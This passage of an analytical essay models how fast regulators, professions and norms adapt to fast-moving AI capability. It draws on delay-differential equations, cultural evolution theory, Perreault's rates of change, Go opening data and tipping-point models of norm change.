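The calculation so far assumes that the institution knows the current size of the gap. If it instead acts on old information, the effect depends on what that information is about.

Suppose a regulator knows its own rules, but its information about the technology is τ years old. It adjusts its rules to fit the technology as it was τ years ago, so its lag grows to v/r + vτ, but it doesn't overshoot.

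Now suppose that it acts on an old estimate of the *gap*, and so ignores corrections that it has already set in motion. After a scandal, for example, it might keep adding requirements because the first ones have not yet shown any effect. The equation for the gap u after a single jump in the target is then:

du/dt = −r u(t − τ)

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the exact thresholds for this equation. If rτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the gap closes smoothly. If rτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the rule overshoots repeatedly, but the swings die away. If rτ is above π/2, the swings grow. If the target keeps moving steadily, the same swings occur around the settled lag v/r.

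If an institution halves its gap every two years, correction is smooth with a delay of up to about 1.1 years and unstable with a delay of more than 4.5 years. If it halves the gap every year, those thresholds fall to 0.5 and 2.3 years. With a three-year delay, the slower institution overshoots and then settles, while the faster one swings ever more widely. Correcting faster without newer information can therefore make matters worse.

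The manual for the modelling software Vensim gives the example of a company that tries to correct inventory errors within one month instead of two. Its production swings become larger because other delays in the system haven't changed.

Cattani (2026), in *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition*, applies the mathematics to whole societies, where pressures build up before institutions recognise them. A society that would be stable with immediate recognition can become unstable if recognition comes late enough. Cattani's scenarios are simulated, so they show that this instability is possible but not that it is common. Real regulators can avoid it by taking into account the measures already on the way before adding more.

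### The needed rule may move more slowly than capability

The main limitation of all these numbers is that the examples set v, the speed at which the *needed rule* changes, equal to the speed of capability change. That is reasonable for a rule that names a particular ability, such as one covering agents that can work through a one-hour task, but it can be badly wrong for a rule written in terms of outcomes. For example, a law that makes a company pay for the harm its products cause may need little rewriting when the products become more capable.

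Biologists draw the same distinction. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) separates the speed of environmental change from B, the amount the best value of a trait shifts for a given change in the environment. If temperature rises quickly but the best egg-laying date barely moves, B is small and birds have little to adapt to. The paper also includes plasticity, b, which measures how much individuals adjust without genetic change. Evolution has to keep up with the environment's speed multiplied by the difference between B and b.

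For institutions, B is how far the needed rule moves with each doubling of capability. b is how far the existing rule adjusts without an amendment, for example when a court applies a general duty of care to a new machine. If capability doubles three times a year but B − b is 0.1, v falls from 3 to 0.3. The institution that halves its gap every two years then settles 0.9 doublings behind, which is a factor of 1.8 instead of 400.

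Plasticity has a similarly large effect in some biological models. Pagel and colleagues cite a prediction that great tits could cope with warming of nearly 0.5°C a year if they keep adjusting their laying dates to the temperature, but only 0.028°C a year if they don't. They are wary of the higher figure because it assumes that the birds' response stays the same in extreme conditions and has no drawbacks. Judges and regulators who stretch old rules to cover new cases may reach similar limits.

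A growing lag also doesn't necessarily mean that control is inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards may have had a margin to spare, while a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. They recommend separate requirements for different kinds of failure, because improvements elsewhere can mask a critical weakness in an overall score. The lag model likewise needs a separate v and r for each rule. For example, a hospital's duty to answer for a wrong diagnosis may hardly need to change, while its procedure for checking an AI system's work may go out of date within months.

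## How culture adapts, and how fast it has been measured to change

The lag model gives each institution a response rate but does not explain what sets it. For customs and professional habits, the rate depends largely on how people learn from one another. Dual inheritance theory describes this learning precisely enough to calculate how long a new habit takes to spread. Archaeologists and biologists have also measured how fast some parts of culture have changed, though the figures are easy to misuse.

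### Whom people learn from

People can learn a habit from their parents (vertical transmission), from teachers and other elders (oblique transmission), or from others of their own generation (horizontal transmission). Genes pass only from parent to child, one generation at a time, but a habit that colleagues copy from one another can spread through a workplace in weeks.

Learning from elders preserves mistakes as well as knowledge. A 25-year-old student who learns a rule from a 55-year-old teacher may be learning what the teacher picked up thirty years earlier, and may use it for another forty. Mesoudi (2017), in *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel*, adds that each generation has more accumulated knowledge to learn than the last. That may lengthen education and eventually slow innovation.

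### How people change what they learn

*Guided variation* happens when people improve something they have learned and pass on the improved version. Genetic mutations are random, but a toolmaker usually has some idea of what would work better. Even so, the process can be slow. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe how American blacksmiths improved the axes that Europeans brought to North America in the seventeenth century. The blacksmiths made the light, rounded back heavier and flatter, so that the axe swung more accurately and could also drive wedges. This small change took at least a hundred years to arise and spread. European shipbuilders took more than five hundred years to develop the modern rudder.

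*Biased transmission* happens when people copy some habits more readily than others. In its simplest form, someone tries two methods and keeps the one that gives better results. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson point out in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* that when results are hard to judge, people can copy whatever is most common locally or follow an expert's advice.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a clear case of copying by prestige. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, professional Go players increasingly played a particular eighth move in one opening, and they won with it reasonably often. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, called the move a poor choice, and it soon vanished from professional play. Prestige can therefore change a habit very quickly, whether or not the change is an improvement.

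Richerson and colleagues note that language also lets people state rules, argue about them and choose between them collectively. A legislature can change the law for everyone on a single day, but people may take years to learn the new rule and act on it.

### The adoption equation

Let p be the share of people who have adopted a new habit. In each step, everyone who has not adopted it meets one other person at random. The chance that this person has the habit is p, and β (beta) is the chance of then copying it. The share of adopters therefore grows by:

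Δp = βp(1 − p)

*Model 3*, a teaching page on simulating cultural evolution, derives this equation and plots the result, an S-curve. The habit spreads slowly at first because few people have it to pass on, fastest when half have adopted it, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to adopt it.

The natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), rises by roughly β in each step. When the share p grows from 1% to 99%, the odds go from 1/99 to 99, so their logarithm rises by 2 ln 99, or about 9.2. The spread therefore takes about 9.2/β steps, which is 18 steps if β is 0.5 and 92 if β is 0.1. A habit that starts with one person in a thousand instead of one in a hundred needs about 2.3/β more steps.

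The length of a step depends on how often people have a chance to copy, which depends partly on the route of transmission. The intervals in this table are illustrative.

| One chance to copy every | 1% to 99% if β = 0.5 | 1% to 99% if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, as with parents and children | About 370 years | About 1,840 years |
| Year, as with annual training | 18 years | 92 years |
| Week, as with close colleagues | 4 months | 21 months |

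In the adoption equation, the response rate rises as more people adopt, whereas the lag model assumes it is constant. The remaining gap is 1 − p, and adoption grows by βp(1 − p) in each step, so the share of the gap closed per step is βp. If β is 0.5, that share is only 0.5% when 1% of people have adopted, but 25% when half have. A profession that adapts by copying therefore responds most slowly when the new practice is still rare.

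A constant response rate fits people who learn for themselves. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, models farmers who each test a new wheat on a small patch of land. Each round, they get a noisy measure of how much better or worse the new wheat is. Farmers switch to it if its measured advantage exceeds a threshold, and switch back if its measured disadvantage exceeds the same threshold. The share of adopters then closes a constant fraction of the distance to its final level each round, so adoption rises fastest at the start.

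A higher threshold makes adoption slower but more accurate. Suppose the true advantage is half a standard deviation of the noise. With a threshold of one standard deviation, adoption closes 38% of the distance to its final level each round, but that level is only 82% because misleading results keep leading some farmers to switch back. With a threshold of two, the final level is 92%, but adoption closes only 7% of the distance each round.

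Henrich compared these curves with the research on how innovations spread, a literature of more than 3,000 studies. Most adoption curves were S-shaped, including those for hybrid maize in Iowa and for not smoking in the United States. The exceptions included doctors with few professional contacts, whose adoption of the antibiotic tetracycline did not start slowly. Henrich concluded that people change their behaviour mainly by biased copying, not by working out the costs and benefits for themselves.

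An S-shaped adoption curve does not prove copying. According to *Model 3*, other processes can also produce an S-curve, and individual learning sometimes does. Copying is a more convincing explanation where independent invention is unlikely. For example, the adoption of postage stamps by 37 countries followed an S-curve, and it is hard to believe that each country thought of stamps separately in such a short time.

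### Copying the majority

If most people in a place have sensible habits, a newcomer who can't judge those habits can do well by copying the majority. Richerson and Boyd argue that this works because many processes make good habits common. Copying the majority also protects a group's habits when people with different ones move in.

One can add majority copying to the adoption equation:

Δp = p(1 − p)[β + D(2p − 1)]

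D is the strength of the preference for the majority. The factor 2p − 1 is negative while fewer than half have adopted the habit, and positive once more than half have.

Suppose that 90% of a hospital's staff follow a good hygiene rule, but nobody can see which infections it prevents, so β is zero. If D is 0.2, majority copying alone raises the share to 91.4% in one step.

Majority copying slows the early spread of a new habit. If β is 0.1, going from 1% to 10% adoption takes about 24 steps without majority copying and about 45 steps when D is 0.05. Once most people have adopted the habit, majority copying speeds up its spread, so going from 50% to 99% takes 34 steps instead of 46. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 108 steps instead of 92, and all of the extra time comes before adoption reaches 50%.

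A stronger preference can stop the new habit from spreading. If β is 0.1 and D is 0.2, the share of adopters falls whenever it is below 25%, even though people can see that the new habit works better. This happens even if nobody loses money or faces disapproval for being different. Payoffs that depend on what others do are a separate obstacle.

### When copied habits go out of date

Copying saves people the trouble of finding things out themselves, but it works only if somebody has found them out recently. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, modelled this with an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Its environment has two possible states, and each suits a different behaviour. Some snerdwumps study the environment and always behave correctly, but studying reduces their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, the environment's state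 is reset at random with probability u, after which older information is no better than a guess.

Let b be the benefit of behaving correctly, c the share of it that individual learning costs, and q the share of snerdwumps that copy. Individual learners gain b(1 − c), whatever the others do. A copier's behaviour goes back to some individual learner, and the chance that this learner lived n generations ago is q^(n−1)(1 − q). The chance that the information is still good is (1 − u)^n. Adding up all the possibilities, and treating copying as free, gives the copier's average gain:

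b(1 − q)(1 − u) / (1 − q(1 − u))

When copiers are rare, they get nearly current information without the effort of learning it themselves, so they do better than individual learners. As they become more common, their information gets older. Its average age is 1/(1 − q) generations, where q is the share of the population that copies, so it is two generations when half the population copies and ten when 90% does. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment.

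Natural selection increases the share of copiers until both groups do equally well. If individual learning uses up half the benefit and u is 10%, this happens when 89% of the population copies. If u is 40%, it happens at 33%, and if u is 50% or more, copying has no advantage. Individual learners always gain b(1 − c), and copiers gain the same once the groups are in balance, so the spread of copying leaves the population no better off.

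That result became known as Rogers's paradox because culture has plainly helped humans, who live almost everywhere on land. Rogers listed several things his model left out. For instance, his snerdwumps did not prefer to copy useful behaviour, did not improve what they copied, and could not choose between copying and learning for themselves based on the quality of the information.

Later researchers put some of these back. In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed learners who copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. Suppose all snerdwumps do this and can tell whether a behaviour works without losing any benefit. Because the previous generation ended up behaving correctly, copying fails only when the environment has switched to its other state, which happens in half of reshuffles. If u is 10%, only 5% of generations lose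 part of the benefit to individual learning. The average gain is then 97.5% of the full benefit, compared with 50% in Rogers's model, and even with u at 40% it is 90%.

These figures depend on people noticing that a habit has stopped working. A cook can tell that a recipe is bad by tasting the food, but a regulator whose rule is meant to prevent rare accidents may not find out for years that it is failing. Until then, the regulator is in much the same position as Rogers's copiers.

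Another answer to the paradox is that human culture accumulates. According to Mesoudi, later models found that copying does benefit a population when people can learn from others what they could never have worked out alone. Boyd and colleagues give the example of the Franklin expedition, whose members spent two winters trapped in the Arctic ice in the 1840s, the second near King William Island. All of them died, although Inuit had lived in the area for centuries using clothing, snow houses and harpoons that no individual could have invented. Young rats, by contrast, copy one another's food preferences, which Boyd and Richerson (1996) note a rat could have learned by itself.

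The best mix of copying and checking depends on how fast the world changes. According to Mesoudi's review, social learning has the advantage at intermediate speeds, when change is too fast for genes to follow but not so fast that what people learn from others is already outdated. In Rogers's model, a population in which 90% copy can match its environment closely (a correlation of 0.9) only if the environment changes about once every 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years. AI is changing far faster than that. If a lawyer learned from a colleague two years ago what AI systems can't do, the time horizon has since doubled more than five times, at METR's central estimate.

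Rogers warned that his model was probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where success depends on what others do. It applies better to judgements of fact, such as whether an AI system can read a scan reliably, than to rules that work only if most people follow them.

### Perreault's measurements

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, made the first systematic comparison of the rates of cultural and biological evolution. Biologists and anthropologists had long assumed that culture evolves faster than genes, but they had little more than examples as evidence, and some of those suggested the opposite. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for almost 700 years, while Galápagos finches change measurably from year to year.

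He collected 573 rates of change in human technologies, mostly from North American archaeology. They covered dimensions such as the length of arrowheads and other points, the thickness of pots, the depth of houses and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out animals in laboratories or in places that people had disturbed.

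To put pots and beaks on one scale, Perreault used a unit called the darwin:

rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. A trait that grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years changes at one darwin. Changes over short intervals can give very large numbers. For example, if the average thickness of pot walls increases by 2.2% in one year, it changes at about 22,000 darwins.

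On average, the technologies changed at 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187. But these averages combine rates measured over intervals of very different lengths, and Perreault found that both kinds of rate fell steeply as the interval got longer. He therefore fitted a line to each group and compared the two at equal intervals.

| Interval | Animal bodies | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | The same |
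| One year | 14,707 (1.4%) | 21,989 (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 (6%) | 349 (42%) |

Technologies changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals over a year and 5.7 times as fast over a thousand years. Culture's advantage in this comparison comes more from continuing to change when animals have nearly stopped than from changing rapidly over short periods.

Many of the animals also breed much faster than people. When Perreault measured change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years, culture changed faster than the animals did at every interval. Boyd and colleagues estimate that it was about 50 times faster.

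Perreault thinks his data probably understate rapid cultural change. If all the pots at a site suddenly look different, an archaeologist often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or new people moved in. He included only populations that seemed to have stayed in one place, so he may have missed some of the fastest changes.

### Why rates fall over longer intervals

Suppose potters make their pots 2% wider one year and 2% narrower the next. Measured over either year, the rate of change is about 20,000 darwins, but measured over both years it is almost zero. Longer intervals include more of these reversals and more periods of little change, which lower the average rate.

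Many traits can also vary only within limits. An arrowhead's size is limited because it has to be heavy enough to do damage and light enough to fly. Once a trait reaches its limit, the total change stops growing, so dividing it by a longer interval gives a lower rate.

How steeply the measured rate of change falls as the interval lengthens depends on the kind of change. A trait that moved steadily in one direction would show the same rate over any interval. If it wandered at random, the rate would fall with the square root of the interval. If it changed once and then stayed the same, a tenfold longer interval would give a tenfold lower rate. The technologies fell between the last two cases. Their rates fell as the 0.6 power of the interval, so an interval a thousand times as long gave a rate about 63 times lower.

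Comparing months of AI progress with centuries of custom is therefore misleading. METR's time horizon, doubling every 131 days, grows at about 1.9 million darwins. That is about 5,500 times as fast as Perreault's thousand-year rate for technologies and 88 times as fast as his one-year rate. Both comparisons use the same AI figure and the same pots and arrowheads, so the ratios differ only because of the interval over which the change in technologies is measured.

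Even the 88 does not measure how much faster AI changes than culture, because hours of work and millimetres of pottery are not comparable units. But the example shows how large the distortion can be. A fair comparison would measure AI and an institution over the same number of years, or estimate how each rate depends on the interval, as Perreault did. The second option is barely possible for AI, since METR's series only goes back to 2019.

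METR's doubling times follow a similar pattern, with the fastest growth measured over the shortest period. Some of the difference may be real acceleration, but a short period is also more likely to catch a burst that later averages out, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating the 89-day doubling time over decades.

Perreault found that at least part of culture's apparent acceleration towards the present comes from how change is measured. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely than ancient ones, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals and get higher rates.

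### Pop songs, cars and finches

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that modern culture changes at about the pace of some animal populations. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they studied 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles in the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and article subjects over time, and compared the changes with those in well-known field studies of Darwin's finches, two kinds of moth and a snail.

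The songs, cars, novels and articles changed a great deal from year to year, but much of the change cancelled out over decades. Leroi says that music stays roughly the same over fifty years even though the songs change. Guitar rock, for instance, goes out of fashion, starts to sound fresh again and returns. He thinks this happens because people like some novelty but not too much, so producers stay close to what audiences already know.

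The animals were not typical, however. Biologists had chosen them in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades, and the paper describes their rates of change as close to the upper limit for organisms, so matching their pace means changing quite fast.

Perreault objected instead to the choice of animals, which had generations of about a year. He told Inside Science for *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that he thought culture should be compared with a species that lives as long as humans do, and that by this standard it changes much faster. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural traits changed faster than human biology. But he defended the one-year comparison, arguing that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write and release.

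Perreault's standard is better for explaining why humans spread across the world while other apes did not. It matters less for the comparison with AI, because a lag builds up in calendar years, however long a generation is. The 2020 study's more useful finding for that comparison is that rapid yearly change can add up to very little. A profession might likewise issue new guidelines every year and still end up close to where it started.

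The study also left out computers and mobile phones because, Leroi told Inside Science, his group had no suitable data on them. He said computers would almost certainly have proved to evolve very fast compared with organisms. The study therefore can't support a claim that modern technology changes slowly.

### From objects to institutions

Neither study measured laws, regulators or courts. Perreault says it is unclear how far his results extend to social norms, institutions or political structures. His method needs something with a meaningful size, and the length of a legal change doesn't show how much effect it has. Adding three words to a statute, for example, can change who pays for an injury. The medical articles come closest to professional practice, but they record what doctors wrote about, not how they treated patients.

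Some cultural traits may change more slowly than others wherever they occur. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates in different world regions* supports this with the finding in its title, which is about how fast traits change relative to one another. It gives no reason to expect different traits, such as insurance law and pottery, to change at the same pace.

Go records provide a rare measurement of how skilled professionals responded to AI. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and compared the mix of opening moves in each period with that of the previous period. Some Japanese openings had remained common for hundreds of years. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong Go programs soon became ordinary study tools. The yearly change in openings rose sharply in 2018, then returned to its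 earlier level within a few years.

That was a fast response, but Go players had unusual advantages. Every game produces a winner, a program can assess each move immediately, and players can try new openings without permission. Beheim's main measure also covers only the first two moves, and he cites other research that found more new moves and better play between 2018 and 2021. The return to slower change might mean that players had finished adapting, or that the programs rated most of their existing moves as good. A medical regulator has none of the players' advantages, so the two years from AlphaGo's victory to the peak are closer to a lower limit for institutions than to a typical delay.

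## Why norms and institutions change more slowly than tools

A Go player can try a new opening and have a result the same evening. Trying a new rule is harder. A player who wants to change the number of points White receives for moving second needs an opponent who agrees and a tournament organiser who will count the game. Molho, Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?*, argue that this difference holds generally. People devise norms and institutions for a purpose, as they do tools, but producing new versions and telling which ones are good is harder than with tools.

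People can improve a tool without understanding it. In one experiment that Molho and colleagues describe, participants moved weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it cover a set distance faster, then passed their solutions on to the next person. The wheels became faster along the chain, but participants still understood them poorly. They did not need a theory because they could judge each wheel by its time.

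A hospital can test a new AI system alone, on old scans whose diagnoses it already knows. But suppose that hospitals would all benefit from telling one another about their AI systems' mistakes. If only one hospital publishes its mistakes, it gets the bad publicity and learns nothing from the others. Reporting has a *frequency-dependent payoff*, which means that its benefit depends on how many others do it, so several hospitals have to agree before any of them can try it. People therefore try out fewer rules than tools, and often they can see an alternative rule at work only by looking at another group.

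The results are also harder to judge. Hospitals with many mistakes to report may like the rule less than hospitals with few, and any effect on patients may take years to appear. Molho and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants clearly improved a technology over time when they could easily judge how well it worked, but showed little sign of improving it when they couldn't. People who are unsure what works also rely more on what others do, which helps keep the existing rule in place.

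This argument is plausible, but it comes from a review that combines separate studies of tools and of norms. The review recommends a direct comparison, in which a chain of participants would improve a rule as others improved the wheel, but nobody has yet run one. Some of the evidence the review cites also shows people readily adopting better institutions. When participants in experiments could choose between a group that punished freeloaders and one that did not, most eventually moved to the group with punishment, where payoffs were higher. However, they could see those payoffs and join a working institution without persuading anyone to create it.

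Some tools are also useless to one person alone. The first telephone was useless until somebody else had one. The important distinction is between things one person can benefit from alone and things that need other users, and most norms need other users.

### The tipping point

A simple model shows how a bad norm can survive even when everyone would prefer a better one. Suppose hospitals exchange scans in pairs, and each hospital labels its scans in an old format or a new one that marks what an AI system has read. Each hospital gains *a* if both use the new format and *b* if both use the old one. If their formats differ, each loses *c*.

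Let p be the share of hospitals that use the new format. If hospitals deal with one another at random, their average payoffs are:

New format: pa − (1 − p)c

Old format: (1 − p)b − pc

The payoffs are equal when p(a + b + 2c) = b + c. Switching therefore pays once the share of users is above the *tipping point*:

p* = (b + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Suppose a is 2 and b is 1, so the new format is worth twice as much as the old one. If a mismatch carries no penalty, the tipping point is one-third of hospitals. When 20% of hospitals use the new format, it yields an average of 0.4 and the old one 0.8, so a hospital that switches alone is worse off. At 50%, the new format yields 1 and the old one 0.5, so the remaining hospitals have a reason to switch.

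If each side loses 3 from a mismatch, the tipping point rises to four-ninths. It can never reach one-half as long as the new format is better, because hospitals that keep the old format also lose from mismatches. Many norms work differently, since people disapprove only of those who break with custom. If only the hospital using the new format loses c, the tipping point becomes (b + c)/(a + b + c), which can be much higher.

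| Cost of a mismatch (c) | Tipping point if both sides pay | Tipping point if only the newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 48% | 85% |

The Cultural Evolution Society's course text *Coordination and norms* simulates a similar model in which only the person following the new norm loses out when two people follow different norms. Its tipping point is h/(δ + h), where δ (delta) is the extra benefit when two people follow the new norm and h is the loss from following it with someone who doesn't. With δ at 1 and h at 0.5, the tipping point is again one-third. The new norm took over every time it started with 40% of the population, and almost never when it started with 30% or less.

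The simulated norm also benefits everyone in the group, including people who don't follow it. This shared benefit doesn't affect the tipping point, however large it is, because nobody has to switch to receive it. If reporting AI mistakes makes all hospitals safer, including those that report nothing, the extra safety is a good reason to want the norm but gives no single hospital a reason to go first.

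In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues reported experiments in which committed minorities of about 25% could overturn an established convention. This threshold varies between norms. In the hospital model, a tipping point of 25% requires the new format to be worth three times as much as the old one if mismatches carry no penalty, and more if they do.

People may also set the penalties too high. Molho and colleagues describe a large laboratory experiment by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) in which participants could set the penalties for failing to coordinate. Participants tended to set them too high, which impeded beneficial changes. A high penalty is useful while a norm is good because it keeps people following the norm, but when circumstances change, the same penalty deters the first people who try something better. A profession that threatens to expel members for departing from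 standard practice may face this problem when that practice goes out of date.

In other experiments in the review, groups facing high risks developed stronger norms, which resisted erosion even after the risk had fallen. Groups coordinated on a new norm when incentives changed enough to make the old one inefficient, though turn-taking norms were harder to displace. Seeing someone break a norm also affected people's behaviour more than seeing someone follow it. A useful norm can therefore decay faster than it formed, unless people punish breaches or have other reasons to follow good examples.

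### Why chance is too slow in large groups

Molho and colleagues describe the change from one norm to another in three phases, which researchers have compared with the biologist Sewall Wright's shifting balance theory. First, enough people act against their immediate interest to bring the group to its tipping point. The rest of the group then adopts the new norm out of self-interest. Finally, other groups adopt it.

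The first phase can take extremely long if it depends on chance. Suppose that in each round every member of a group has a 10% chance of trying the new norm, independently of the others. The average wait until enough members try it in the same round is:

| Group size | Tipping point of one-third | Tipping point of four-ninths |
|---|---|---|
| 9 people | 19 rounds | 120 rounds |
| 18 people | 156 rounds | About 5,800 rounds |

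Doubling the size of the group multiplies the wait by about 8 at the lower tipping point and by about 48 at the higher one. A profession with thousands of members would practically never change in this way. The penalty for mismatches also affects the wait far more than it affects the tipping point. In the group of 18, raising the tipping point from 33% to 44% makes the wait 37 times as long.

These numbers apply when people act independently. If half the members of a group agree to switch on the same day, they immediately pass either tipping point, whether the group has 18 members or 18,000. Organising that agreement may be difficult, but it avoids a very long wait, and people know how to work on it.

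### How norms spread from group to group

Once a group has a better norm, other groups may acquire it. In *cultural group selection*, a group's institutions spread because the group grows, conquers others, attracts migrants or has neighbours who imitate it. Some of these routes can be far faster than others.

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of clans in New Guinea to estimate the speed of the slowest route of institutional change, in which groups with worse institutions fail and others replace them. Turchin writes in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that a clan typically ended when it lost a war and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis et al. concluded that a beneficial trait would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups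 this way.

A rough calculation gives similar times. Suppose each group without the norm has a 16.7% chance of failing per generation, groups with the norm never fail, and the survivors replace the lost groups in proportion to their numbers. The odds of a group having the norm then rise by a factor of 1.2 each generation, and the norm takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites a lower failure rate from the same research, 10% per generation, which gives about 1,040 years. Both times are optimistic, since groups with the norm sometimes lose wars too.

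Even 1,000 years may be too short for some norms. Turchin points out that clans are very small and that most of these wars were between clans of the same ethnic group. A winning clan often had much the same language and customs as the clan it defeated. Whole ethnic groups disappeared far more slowly, and New Guinea still has more than a thousand languages. Wars between clans could therefore do little to replace a norm that a whole ethnic group shared.

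The New Guinea records also contain little information about which customs helped clans win, as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) acknowledge in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*. The estimate shows how fast selection could spread a norm, but nobody observed it happening. The paper gives a clearer example from southern Sudan, where the bridewealth customs of the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people, led them to maintain larger tribes than the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer could therefore put more fighters into a dispute, and they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many Dinka survived and became members of Nuer tribes. Conquest can spread customs faster than the New Guinea figures suggest, though with terrible harm to the losers.

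In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson used a model to show that norms that benefit a group can spread quickly when people copy successful neighbours, without any group having to fail. In the model, people can also combine good norms that began in different groups.

The Cultural Evolution Society course text shows how this works with two groups and the same tipping point of one-third. At the start, 60% of the first group and 10% of the second follow the better norm. If people observe only their own group, the norm takes over in the first group and dies out in the second. If 1% of their observations are of the other group, a few people in the second group adopt the norm, but they do badly among neighbours who don't follow it, and it still fails to spread. At 2%, the number of adopters in the second group fluctuates more widely until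 it passes the tipping point, and the norm then takes over.

The shared benefit had no effect within a single group, but it does affect copying between groups. People in the simulation copy someone with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is that person's payoff minus their own. Once everyone in the first group follows the norm, each person there has a payoff of 3, while almost everyone in the second has a payoff of about 1. A member of the second group who sees someone from the first therefore copies them 88% of the time. Without the shared benefit, the first group's payoff would be 2 and the chance would be 73%. Similarly, a rule that makes a whole country better off can attract imitators abroad even if it gave no individual at home a reason to adopt it first.

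Imitation's speed advantage depends on how often people look at other groups and how readily they copy them. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) say in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that new norms and practices often spread completely in less than one generation. That would make imitation at least twenty times as fast as the New Guinea estimate, although this compares different norms in different societies.

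Boyd and colleagues' paper responds to Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues, whose models suggested that culture can make it harder for cooperation to evolve. Much of the disagreement is about whether groups stay different enough for selection between them to work. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people. Half the groups started with one norm and half with the other, and 2% of the people whom members considered copying came from outside their group. When people copied better-off individuals only slightly more often than others, differences between groups soon accounted for about 20% of the variation in behaviour, and the groups became mixtures of both norms. When this preference was fifty times as strong, the share was about 80%, and most groups kept a clear local norm.

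Both sides' mathematics can be right because they assume different speeds of learning. Boyd and colleagues argue that their assumption fits the evidence on how fast people copy. There is also a tension in the argument, because fast local learning keeps groups different but also makes a newcomer's norm disappear quickly where few people share it.

Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, asks whether the spread of norms by imitation is group selection, since individuals do the copying. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* similarly distinguishes processes that act on whole groups, such as conquest, from decisions by individuals to copy or to move. This distinction helps to explain why norms change more slowly through group-level processes than through individual decisions, since a group may fail once in several generations, while its members can copy a neighbour at any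 time.

Institutions can only copy what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of lobster-fishing gangs, who can see the radio antennas on their neighbours' boats but not a good bookkeeping system on shore. Radios may spread by imitation, while bookkeeping may spread only because gangs without it fail. Similarly, a regulator can read another country's AI law in an afternoon, but the law may work largely because of the habits and unwritten knowledge of the people who enforce it.

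### When people choose a rule together

People can change institutions deliberately, without waiting for chance or for their neighbours to fail. Richerson and colleagues distinguish blind forces in cultural evolution, such as random error and natural selection, from *agentic* ones, in which people's decisions direct the change. After the two world wars, for instance, governments set up the League of Nations and then the United Nations, partly to prevent wars from deciding which institutions survived. They made the first attempt without waiting 500 years, although the success of these bodies was far from complete.

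A collective decision can change a norm when nobody can sensibly go first. If a country wants drivers to switch sides of the road, no driver can safely start alone. But the government can set a day and hour for the switch, and if people expect one another to obey, switching then becomes the safe thing to do. A law may therefore change what people do before custom has changed, because it changes what they expect of one another.

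It can also change the payoffs. Suppose the government fines hospitals that keep the old scan format, and that the average fine is f per exchange. The tipping point then falls to:

p* = (b + c − f) / (a + b + 2c)

If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, a fine of 2 halves the tipping point from 44% to 22%. Any fine above 4 removes it, and even the first hospital gains by switching. These figures are the average fines that hospitals expect to pay per violation. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the fine must be 8 to average 2. An unenforced law may leave the tipping point unchanged, unless people obey it for other reasons.

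Some imposed institutions have had lasting effects. After the Revolution of 1789, France occupied some German regions, where it introduced equality before the law and abolished guilds. Molho and colleagues cite research showing that the regions France occupied for longer have more technological innovation today. France imposed the new rules without waiting for local custom to change, but its power to do so came from conquest.

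Customs can also change before laws do. Richerson and colleagues consider China's one-child policy unnecessary because the country's shift to smaller families was already well advanced when the government introduced it. Legislators who don't know how fast customs are changing on their own may impose a burdensome rule for little benefit.

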